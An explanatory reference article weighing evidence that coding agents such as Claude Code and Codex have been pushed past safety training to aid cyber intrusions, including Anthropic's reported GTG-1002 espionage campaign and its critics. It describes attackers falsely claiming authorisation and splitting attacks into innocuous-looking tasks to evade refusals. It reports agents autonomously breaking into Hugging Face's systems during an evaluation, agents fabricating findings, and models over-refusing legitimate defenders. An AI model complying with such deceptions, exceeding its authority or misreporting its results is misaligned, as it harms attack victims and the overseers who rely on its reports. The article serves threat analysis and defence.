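# Can frontier coding agents be pushed past their safety training to support cyberattacks? The evidence and the doubts

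## Coding agents, their safeguards and what counts as getting past them

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software. It combines a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands on a computer, step by step, until it finishes a task. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI, are two prominent examples. Programmers use them to build and repair software, but finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The developers therefore train their models to decline requests for help with attacks, and they add further protections.

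Attackers try to get past these safeguards. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, reports that a group with probable ties to China used Claude Code in a September 2025 espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. People disagree about how often such attempts work and how much attackers gain when they do, partly because they use the same words for different things.

### What a coding agent does

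If you ask a chatbot how to repair a program, it describes a repair, which a person must carry out and ask about again if it doesn't work. A coding agent has tools that let it make the repair itself; without them, the same model can only reply with text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a session into three phases that blend into one another: the agent gathers context by searching and reading files, acts by editing them or running commands, and checks the result. Each result goes back into the model and informs the next step, and one task can take dozens of steps.

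The scaffold (Anthropic calls it the "harness") is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and sequence of tasks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that the offensive power of security-testing agents comes from the scaffold rather than the model, which often refuses the same task when asked directly. It also concluded that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy. A model's refusal in a chat is therefore weak evidence about what it will do inside an agent.

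The claim about where the power comes from probably holds less well for newer models. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested three recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in a general-purpose scaffold. The models completed 59% to 64% of the risky security tasks whose results the researchers could check.

Agents also differ in how much they may do unsupervised. Shahriar and colleagues use a scale that runs from systems that only make recommendations to systems that plan and carry out a whole job with little or no human involvement. The scale ranks agents by the authority people give them, not by their skill, so the same model can sit at either end. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes models working alone for "hours or even days".

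All this makes mistakes more harmful. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas an agent may already have acted. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that agents' failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to step in. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that the user can undo the change, but Anthropic warns that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases. Users can also have the agent ask before it runs a command. This protects users from their own agents, but it does not protect a third party when the user is the attacker, because the attacker is the one approving the commands.

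### Intrusions, misuse and hijacking

An intrusion is a sequence of jobs. The intruder learns what computers the target has, looks for a way in and gains access to one machine. The intruder then moves through the network to other machines, gathering the access rights each move requires, and finally takes or destroys data, often after arranging a way to come back. An agent might help with one of these jobs or all of them, and "the attackers used AI" is true in either case. Bengio and colleagues note that most tests of AI systems measure isolated skills rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

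An agent can end up helping an attacker in two ways. In misuse, the attacker is the user, who opens or steals an account and asks the agent for help. In hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something an innocent user's agent will read as it works, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, and the agent follows them against the user's wishes.

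Whether attackers can push agents past their safety training is a question about misuse, and success rates for hijacking are not evidence on it. A hijacked agent fails to tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, while a misused agent follows its user's instructions when it should have declined. The alarming results in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* are about hijacking. The paper, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model.

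One prominent incident fits neither description. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agents were OpenAI's own, and according to Saebo and colleagues they acted entirely on their own initiative during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident is good evidence that agents can damage real systems, but it is little evidence of how well safeguards hold up against a malicious customer, since no customer was involved.

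### The layers of safeguards

Safeguards are all the measures a developer takes to prevent misuse. Developers use several at once so that if one fails, another may still work. Security engineers call this defence in depth.

The earliest safeguard is safety training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Declining one is called a refusal. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse to steal credentials, for example. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to do something this training should have made it decline. Even a simple lie counts if the model accepts it.

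Classifiers are separate models that screen requests or outputs during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce malicious software, the system can add instructions to steer the main model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether.

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals who verify their identity can do work that the safeguards would otherwise block. More dangerous work requires stricter proof of identity. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, and its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, acknowledges that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

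Monitoring means reviewing what accounts have already done. An attacker can split a job into pieces that each look harmless, and a filter that checks one piece at a time will pass them all. To catch this, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for patterns across an account. These investigations can lead to a warning or a ban, though a ban usually comes after the agent has done some of the work.

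Model refusals, classifier blocks and ordinary technical failures need to be counted separately because they are easy to confuse. Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals, in their broad sense of the word, from seven closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service or its partners. In 5,586 of those cases, a filter stopped the session or the service switched to a different model. The model itself declined in the other 28. A count of "refusals" may therefore be almost useless as a measure of safety training. The results also don't show whether the models would have helped without the filters, because the researchers ended each run as soon as a filter acted, often before the model had done any work.

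Safety training is the only layer that is part of the model itself. The others run on the developer's or host's systems, so they don't apply when an attacker downloads a capable open-weight model and runs it privately.

### Permission, and why the model cannot check it

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to test a company's server for weaknesses. This is ordinary professional work, called penetration testing, if the company hired that person to do it, but it is a crime in many countries if the company did not give permission. The request and every command the agent runs can be identical in both cases. The difference is whether the company gave permission, which depends on a contract or conversation that isn't in the model's input.

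Much of security work consists of dual-use requests, which a legitimate tester and an attacker could make in the same words. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that a user's intent cannot be reliably inferred from the request. They gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different preambles. All three models complied with one request and refused the other, which had an incriminating preamble that an attacker would leave out.

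A user's claim to have permission doesn't show that a request is legitimate, since people can lie about it. But treating the claim as suspicious penalises honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of requests from legitimate defenders, found that models refused 21.8% of requests that included a statement of authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When Saebo and colleagues added ordinary explanations of who was asking and why, three of five models hardly changed. A fourth became less helpful with safe requests, and the fifth became less strict with risky ones.

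Linder and colleagues propose that developers ignore stated purpose and judge the technical content of a request: how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm could follow, how much expertise it would replace, and how much and how often defenders need it. This helps at the extremes but not much with the server test, where the content is the same whoever is asking and a developer must choose which mistake to make more often. The content is also hard to grade. Three security experts working for Saebo and colleagues scored how far various demonstrations of a flaw would carry an attacker. Any two of them gave the same score on a four-point scale only about half the time, although they agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky 82% of the time.

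Safeguards that are too strict can block defenders' work. After the July 2026 intrusion, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the Hugging Face security team's investigation was blocked by safeguards that, in the team's words, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Identity schemes try to establish whether a user has permission to test a system without relying on the model's judgement. Corporate and government teams that apply to do offensive testing under Anthropic's programme must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic still has to take the organisation's word for this, but it has identified the organisation and can cut off its access.

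### Four questions in one

"Can attackers push coding agents past their safety training to support cyberattacks?" runs together four questions that can have different answers:

1. Did the agent comply?
2. Did its output work?
3. Did an attack succeed?
4. Did the attacker gain anything over the alternatives?

Compliance is the easiest to measure. The compliance rate is the share of malicious requests that a model attempts rather than refuses, and an attempt counts even if it is useless.

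An agent's agreement to help doesn't show that its output works, because it can agree and still produce a program that does not run. Saebo and colleagues also found 12 runs that ended in a refusal or a block but left working attack material among the agent's files. Even when a program works by making faulty software crash, it proves that the flaw exists but may be far from giving anyone control of the machine. The same researchers gave models ready-made demonstrations of flaws and asked them to build full attacks. With demonstrations that were already nearly finished attacks, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27. With demonstrations one grade lower, they rose only from 14 to 17 out of 24.

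A real attack succeeds when it achieves its aim against a target with whatever defences it has. In published studies, the "attack success rate" is the share of malicious test requests scored as successful. Each study sets its own definition of success, which is often much weaker, and some count a harmful answer from the model as enough. To recognise a real attack and check an account of it, outsiders depend on indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as addresses or file fingerprints.

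Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the AI system than with the best alternative. For a simple task, that alternative may be a web search, and Linder and colleagues note that AI help with such tasks may add little beyond that. For a harder task, it may be a skilled accomplice or an open-weight model that rarely refuses requests.

A coding agent can comply with an attacker's request and produce working code that leads to a successful attack, yet give him nothing he lacked. In an invented case, a man with some technical training wants the customer list of a small furniture shop. He falsely tells a coding agent that he looks after the shop's server and asks it to check the server for known weaknesses. The agent accepts this claim and writes a checking program, which works after two corrections and finds an old flaw that the shop never repaired. He gets in and copies the list. But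 he already had a free scanning tool on his laptop that would have found the same flaw in the same ten minutes.

If he had no training and could not have used the scanner, or if he had the agent check five thousand shops overnight, the uplift might be large. The record of the session with the furniture shop could still be identical.

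## The case that attackers already use coding agents for intrusions

The fullest case that attackers already use coding agents for intrusions comes from Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse of Claude, the company's family of models. The team can see what an attacker asked for and what the agent then did, which victims and outside researchers usually can't. In three reports published between August 2025 and September 2026, it argues that criminals and spies now have AI carry out attacks as well as give advice. The reports also acknowledge that Anthropic's safeguards let these attackers work for a while.

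### Extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) begins with a cybercriminal whom the company calls GTG-2002. The attacker used Claude Code to break into organisations and copy their records, then threatened to publish the stolen records unless the victims paid. The ransoms were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more.

Anthropic considered it new for an agent to do so much of this work. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and moved through networks. It then sorted the stolen files, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The attacker had given it standing guidance but left many decisions to it, including which data to take. Anthropic concluded that with this kind of help, "a single operator can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team".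 In the guidance, the attacker also falsely claimed to be testing networks under official support contracts.

People usually describe this as an attack on 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic wrote in its full report that the operation was "potentially affecting at least 17 distinct organizations", and in the accompanying announcement, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), that the attacker "targeted" them. Neither phrase gives the number of successful break-ins. Anthropic describes data stolen from a defence contractor, a financial institution and more than one healthcare provider, so on its account several of the attacks worked. It doesn't say how many did, or whether anybody paid.

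Anthropic banned the accounts and passed technical indicators to partners. It also began building a classifier for this type of activity, which suggests its existing classifiers weren't detecting it reliably.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case came three months later, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September, Anthropic had detected a group, GTG-1002, using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In a web summary with the same title, the company expressed "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state.

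Anthropic "validated a handful of successful intrusions". It doesn't name the victims or give an exact number, but it says the agent got into major technology corporations and government agencies. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

The operators built their own scaffold around Claude Code. After a person entered a target, the scaffold broke the attack into small technical jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude working in parallel, and used the results to select the next jobs. The agents surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, they tried stolen passwords on other machines, searched databases and sorted what they found by its value as intelligence. They kept written records as they went, so an operator could resume after days away or hand the work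 to someone else. Anthropic thinks other teams later took over some of the access.

Most of the attack tools were ordinary security programs that anyone can obtain. The group focused its own engineering on connecting them to the model, and Anthropic inferred from this that the method could spread quickly to people with fewer resources.

#### Who did what

Human operators made three kinds of decision themselves: whether to go from surveying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign. Between these decisions, the agents worked alone for long stretches. In one example from the full report, an agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving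 the attack. In another, which involved extracting a database, the agent worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, a widely quoted figure based on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than people can type. Anthropic's web summary originally gave the rate as thousands per second, an error the company corrected the next day. The model also took in far more data than it produced as text, as one would expect if it was processing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

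This is good evidence that software was driving the agents, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage, because the share depends on what is counted and Anthropic hasn't published its calculation. Nearly all the requests were automated. For time spent, the two examples above suggest the agent's share was between 86% and 99%. Its share of decisions to go ahead was close to zero, because people made those themselves. Anthropic also describes the 80 to 90% figure inconsistently, as a share of "tactical" work in the full report and of the whole campaign in the summary. The figure is probably best read as a rough estimate of how much of the work the agents did.

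#### Why Claude complied, and what stopped the campaign

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work and gives two reasons why the training failed. The operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. They also used a scaffold that gave each agent only a small piece of the attack, which looked legitimate without the context that would have revealed its purpose. Both methods exploit the model's inability to check whether the work is authorized.

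The model missed the attack, but it went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group had been active by then. Over the next ten days, the company worked out how far the campaign reached, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and started work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

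Claude was also unreliable. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This unreliability also makes investigation harder, because an agent's report that it has broken in doesn't prove that it has. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions but doesn't explain how. It also published no indicators of compromise, which critics objected to.

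The figures at the start of this reference come from MITRE's catalogue entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, which cites a single source for practically every detail. Those details match Anthropic's report, so the entry is not independent confirmation. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic in one respect, as it does not call the group state-sponsored.

### The spread to other attackers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) argues that well-funded state groups are no longer the only attackers who can use coding agents for intrusions. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included suspected state groups, criminals after money and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic writes that GTG-1002's way of working "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", partly because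 anyone can now download a scaffold that does much of what GTG-1002 had to build.

Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and it says they aren't typical misuse. They can therefore show that some people in each class work this way, but not how many.

The case with the clearest numbers is that of GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had gained internal access to at least 14. The activist stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some of them from minors. The activist also took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions,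 and then built a dark-web search engine where visitors could look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name.

GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security. The confirmed harm was much more limited. Anthropic describes the group taking student data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and gaining access to a retailer's live systems. The group also had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one such effort produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

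The most striking claims about speed concern suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. After breaking into one software provider, they stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate systems, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". In another break-in, the attackers used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

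Secondhand reports can inflate figures like these. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, in which it identified more than 20 organisations "targeted" in planning, reconnaissance or live operations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20. The confirmed thefts are still serious, and include mail records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

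Anthropic notes that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It also cautions that a more autonomous attack isn't necessarily more harmful, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious cases. In the Russian operation, for example, a person made each targeting decision, although some supporting jobs ran on a schedule with nobody involved. This human involvement weakens the claim that agents carry out attacks on their own, but a defender suffers the same loss either way.

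Anthropic doesn't explain how the attackers in the cyber cases got Claude to comply or give figures for how often it refused them, which limits what these cases can show about safety training. It does say that none of the malicious cyber activity involved its strongest models, and that some of the attackers used access stolen from paying customers.

However, outsiders can check more of this report than of the one on GTG-1002. For most of the cyber cases, Anthropic published indicators of compromise, such as network addresses, which victims can use to confirm that an attacker was there. But victims can't tell from the indicators what part Claude played in the attack, because an address looks the same whether a person or an agent was behind it.

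### What other developers report

Google agrees with much of this. Its threat intelligence group sees misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, and also gets evidence from the victims' side through Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a suspected Chinese actor using agents against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. It also reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thinks that discovering it early may have prevented this. Like Anthropic, Google found attackers lying about who they were, in this case by posing as security experts to get Gemini's help. But it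 also observed that attackers, like everyone else, most often used these models for research and troubleshooting.

Later in the year, reports focused more on agents. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covered Google's September findings, which come close to Anthropic's claim that AI has levelled the field. CyberInsider highlighted one case from those findings, in which a criminal used a team of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. In November the company published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

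*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), published in Newsweek, presents more modest evidence than its title suggests. Google's researchers found an exposed server containing an AI-driven system designed to attack companies before they had installed the latest security updates. The server also held data stolen from victims, so at least some intrusions had worked, although it isn't clear that the AI system was responsible for them. Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. It also noted that some AI-generated exploits failed and that these tools often leave recognisable traces. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unrepaired flaws, only much faster and in greater numbers.

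Google's findings are good evidence that attackers use agents, but weaker evidence that attackers push frontier agents past their safety training. Google doesn't believe that the criminals developed the zero-day exploit with Gemini, and Matthews's account doesn't establish which model was running on the exposed server. An attacker could have used an open-weight model that rarely refuses anything and so has little safety training to get past.

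According to Anthropic, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a report in July 2026 on a method that GTG-20006 used to steal data and deliver malware through hotel networks. The report is some outside evidence that the method exists, but Anthropic doesn't cite it as evidence that Claude was involved.

OpenAI has sounded the least alarmed. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), it reported that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive capabilities from its models. In the full version, it added that the people it had banned were fitting AI into their existing workflows rather than designing new ones around it. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mostly about scams and covert influence operations, and none focuses on network intrusion.

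OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic also says that its attackers used familiar methods, and that none of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders. Both companies agree that AI makes attackers faster. In 2025 OpenAI saw this as an improvement to what attackers already did, while Anthropic thinks it changes who can carry out such attacks, because a lone criminal used to lack the labour available to a state. The companies also disagree about who does the work. OpenAI describes people who use AI as one tool among several, while Anthropic describes agents that carry out most of an intrusion.

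An attacker used OpenAI's agent as well as Anthropic's to breach 14 companies, according to *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026). OpenAI's case studies include no intrusions, but companies choose what to publish, so this absence shouldn't be taken as evidence that its agents are harder to misuse.

### The argument, premise by premise

Anthropic's argument has roughly five premises, although Anthropic doesn't lay it out step by step. The conclusion that attackers already use coding agents for intrusions requires only that the agents comply and that some of the attacks succeed. The larger warning, that a lone criminal can now do what used to take a state, requires all five premises.

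1. *Attackers get coding agents to do intrusion work that safety training should have made them decline.* This no longer rests on the developer's word alone. Investigators recovered the logs behind the 14 breaches that Fadilpašić describes, so there is a record of an attacker's sessions from outside the companies that make the agents. For GTG-2002 and GTG-1002, however, Anthropic is the only source for what the attackers told Claude and what it did in response.

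2. *The agents do most of the hands-on work, while people choose targets and approve the important steps.* For the cases that made this claim famous, it rests on the developer's word alone. Nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the 80 to 90% for GTG-1002 or check that agents did "nearly all" of the work for the ShinyHunters affiliates, because the session records aren't public.

3. *Some of these intrusions succeed against real organisations.* Anthropic's word is all there is for the "handful" of successes by GTG-1002 and for the August 2025 extortion case, as it named no victims in either. For most of the 2026 cases, the published indicators let victims check part of the story. The recovered logs are separate evidence that attacks with coding agents can succeed.

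4. *The method has spread to states, criminals and individuals.* As a statement about Claude, this rests on the developer's word alone, and on cases that the developer selected. Google independently reports that both state-backed groups and criminals are adopting agents, which makes the general trend credible. Neither company has published the figures one would need to say how common the practice is.

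5. *The agents let these people do things that would otherwise have been beyond them.* This is the developer's judgement alone, and it is the least secure premise of the five. Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, and it tries to assess the gain in speed, scale and depth. But it has no comparison with similar attackers who worked without AI, or with a different model. The activist who got into 14 organisations may have been a beginner whom Claude made dangerous, or a capable programmer who would have got into several of them anyway.

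## The case that reported success is overstated

Anthropic published its account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign on 13 November 2025, and by the next day security researchers were criticizing it. Much of what they said reached a wider public through an article on the technology news site Ars Technica, which other outlets then quoted. In its strongest form, their case is that a company that sells AI announced a historic first and gave outsiders no way to check it. On this view, a skilled team used ordinary hacking tools and an unreliable AI assistant to break into a few of its roughly thirty targets.

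Some critics dismissed the paper entirely. Daniel Card, a security professional, called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn said on 16 November that the paper "smells like bullshit", in a post that The Stack quoted.

### Autonomy and safeguards are separate questions

Most of the critics argued about how much the agents did alone and how much it mattered. Whether Claude's safeguards failed is a separate question that takes much less evidence to settle. Even if the agents did only a fifth of the work Anthropic credits them with, they still did things their safety training should have made them decline.

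In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure for the AI's autonomy hard to accept and described "a hybrid model" in which people directed the AI. But she said the attackers appeared to have got past Claude's restrictions in much the way Anthropic describes. Seun Ajao, who lectures in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought the story was probably overstated, but said that some details "ring true", including the account of how the attackers got round the safeguards.

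Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos saw nothing new to defend against. But in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he also assumed that the attacker "used an AI agent to take the place of the human" who would normally operate the tools, which requires that the agent complied.

The main exception is Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get so much out of the models. Several other critics didn't discuss the safeguards in the remarks these outlets quoted. The criticism of GTG-1002 therefore contains very little argument that Claude's safety training held, although these critics may not agree that it failed.

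### Nothing for outsiders to check

The day after Anthropic published its report, security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it included no indicators of compromise. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote in a post quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. As djnn pointed out, security teams publish such reports so that others can search their own networks for the same attacker, which is hard to do without indicators. djnn also wanted to know which tools the group had used, what it had taken and who was at risk.

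Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for different evidence: prompts, code samples, failures, and how often people had to step in.

Easterly's list addresses what was new in Anthropic's account more directly than indicators do, since indicators don't reveal an agent's part in an attack. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that Volexity, a security company, had published a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity included indicators, but it still had to infer the group's use of language models from signs such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaign, and it warned that no single piece of evidence could be conclusive.

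Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers the practical complaint, since some defenders could look for the group. But it does little to help anyone judge whether the account is true, because the public doesn't know who received the indicators or what the recipients found.

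The objection is weaker against Anthropic's September 2026 report, which gives indicators for several cases. The hotel attacks in its case on GTG-20006 also have outside support, as Microsoft had already reported on the method. Anomali (2026), a security company, summarised researchers' findings that the campaign had been running since early May and was run by a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting on that group. The hotel campaign therefore almost certainly happened, but Anthropic's account is still the only evidence of what Claude did in it. The logs that investigators recovered from a different attacker are much better evidence of what a model did than any list of addresses.

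### Eighty to ninety per cent of what?

Anthropic's full report and its web summary describe the 80 to 90% figure differently, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out. The full report also gives a third version, putting the human operators' share at 10 to 20% of "total effort".

That last phrase is hard to reconcile with what Klein told CyberScoop. He said that people built the scaffold, and that building it was the hardest part of the system. He also said that after surveying a target, Claude returned its findings to a person and waited for them to be reviewed before going on to the next step. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram where a human checked the output or sent the model back to work.

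People's share of the hours worked depends heavily on whether building the scaffold counts. Anthropic's two timed examples, one of breaking in and one of extracting a database, add up to at most 10 hours of agent time and 30 minutes of operator time. If all 30 targets had taken that long, the agents would have worked for 300 hours and the operators for 15. If the scaffold also took one engineer 500 hours to build, an invented number because Anthropic hasn't published the real one, people would account for about 63% of the hours. If the group then used the same scaffold against 300 targets, people's share would drop to about 18%, even though the agents hadn't changed.

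Klein also estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. This may be the same estimate in a different form, since a person who does the work of ten with an agent's help has left nine-tenths of it to the agent. He added that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", which is close to what Mitrokotsa said. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* cites a Wall Street Journal report that people mostly typed short instructions to continue or stop, or asked Claude whether it was sure. These messages take seconds to type, but an operator who asks whether Claude is sure at the right moment has noticed a mistake and may have saved hours of wasted work.

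Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial and that the worrying part was how much of their coordination the AI had handled. He compared the campaign to a "hello world" program, which beginners write first to show that a programming language works.

The sceptics also questioned the agents' capability. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that independent researchers had found that agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input and were not much better at automating attacks than tools that had existed for decades. This argument was reasonable in November 2025 but is much weaker now. Nobody directed the attack when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic now describes operations in which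 groups of agents worked against several victims in parallel for hours or days. Ready-made scaffolds are also now available to download, so later attackers could largely skip the part that Klein called the most human-intensive.

This evidence makes Anthropic's account of September 2025 less surprising than it looked at the time, but it doesn't prove that agents did 80 to 90% of the work by any measure. Anthropic's later claim about one of the 2026 thefts, "nearly all of the work", is no clearer than the percentage was about how work is measured.

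### A handful out of thirty

Anthropic claimed only a "handful" of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* treats this success rate as a reason to doubt that the campaign revealed a dangerous new capability. CyberScoop overstated the result when it wrote that Anthropic had said the group used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations", and heise online understated it when it wrote that the attack had been prevented.

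If a handful means five, the group got into about one target in six. It is difficult to say whether that is a poor result, because nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same organisations, and a spy agency may be satisfied with getting into one government department and no chemical companies. Ajao thought the low rate made the story more believable, since a company making up a success for its product would presumably have made up a bigger one.

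The later figures are mixed. The activist GTG-50029 got into at least a third of the targets, but Anthropic describes successful intrusions at only three of GTG-10007's roughly fifty targets. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, but Anthropic doesn't say how many he got into. His stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed.

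Success rates also matter less when each attempt takes little effort. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, explains that skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because each attack took a lot of effort. If an agent does most of the work, attacking ten small firms can be worthwhile even if only one attack succeeds. This prediction about costs is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published what any of these attackers spent.

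### Invented findings

The evidence that most complicates Anthropic's headline claim is the company's own report that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* takes this to mean that Claude may have hallucinated the information it was supposed to have stolen. That probably goes too far if applied to the whole campaign, because Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions itself.

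Some of an agent's mistakes hurt the attacker more than others. A made-up password is a nuisance, but it fails as soon as someone tries it. Discovering that a supposedly secret document is public takes more effort, because someone who knows the subject has to look at it. If the agent wrongly reports that a system has no weaknesses, the attacker may never find out. CyberScoop concluded that attackers can't rely on the output at each stage unless technical experts review and correct it. This counts against the idea that agents let beginners carry out espionage, since beginners are the least able to do that review.

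By 2026 several groups had software doing part of this checking. Anthropic describes attackers whose systems tested reported findings before anyone relied on them, and one attacker whose agents vetted findings from different AI models. This works best where there is a plain test of success, such as whether a login works, and helps less where findings need judgement. Anthropic's count of what GTG-10007's agents produced in a month still refers to "possible" unknown flaws, although the group confirmed some flaws in its own laboratory. Invented findings have therefore become more of an ongoing burden than the "obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks" that Anthropic described in 2025.

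### Ordinary tools

Beaumont also complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. PC Gamer reported that Bob Rudis of GreyNoise Intelligence, a security firm, took a similar view. He accepted that AI speeds up work for a tiny fraction of attackers and probably lowers their labour costs, but said it "doesn't expand the threat model in a meaningful way". Card pointed out that attackers use simple scripts to wreck the many organisations that still have weak passwords and unpatched servers.

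Anthropic agrees about the tools, so the disagreement is over whether speed counts as something new. Mitchell thought that defenders faced the same attacks but had much less time to spot them, which is a disadvantage for a team that takes a day to respond to an alert. Easterly identified a gap in the evidence when she said that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools.

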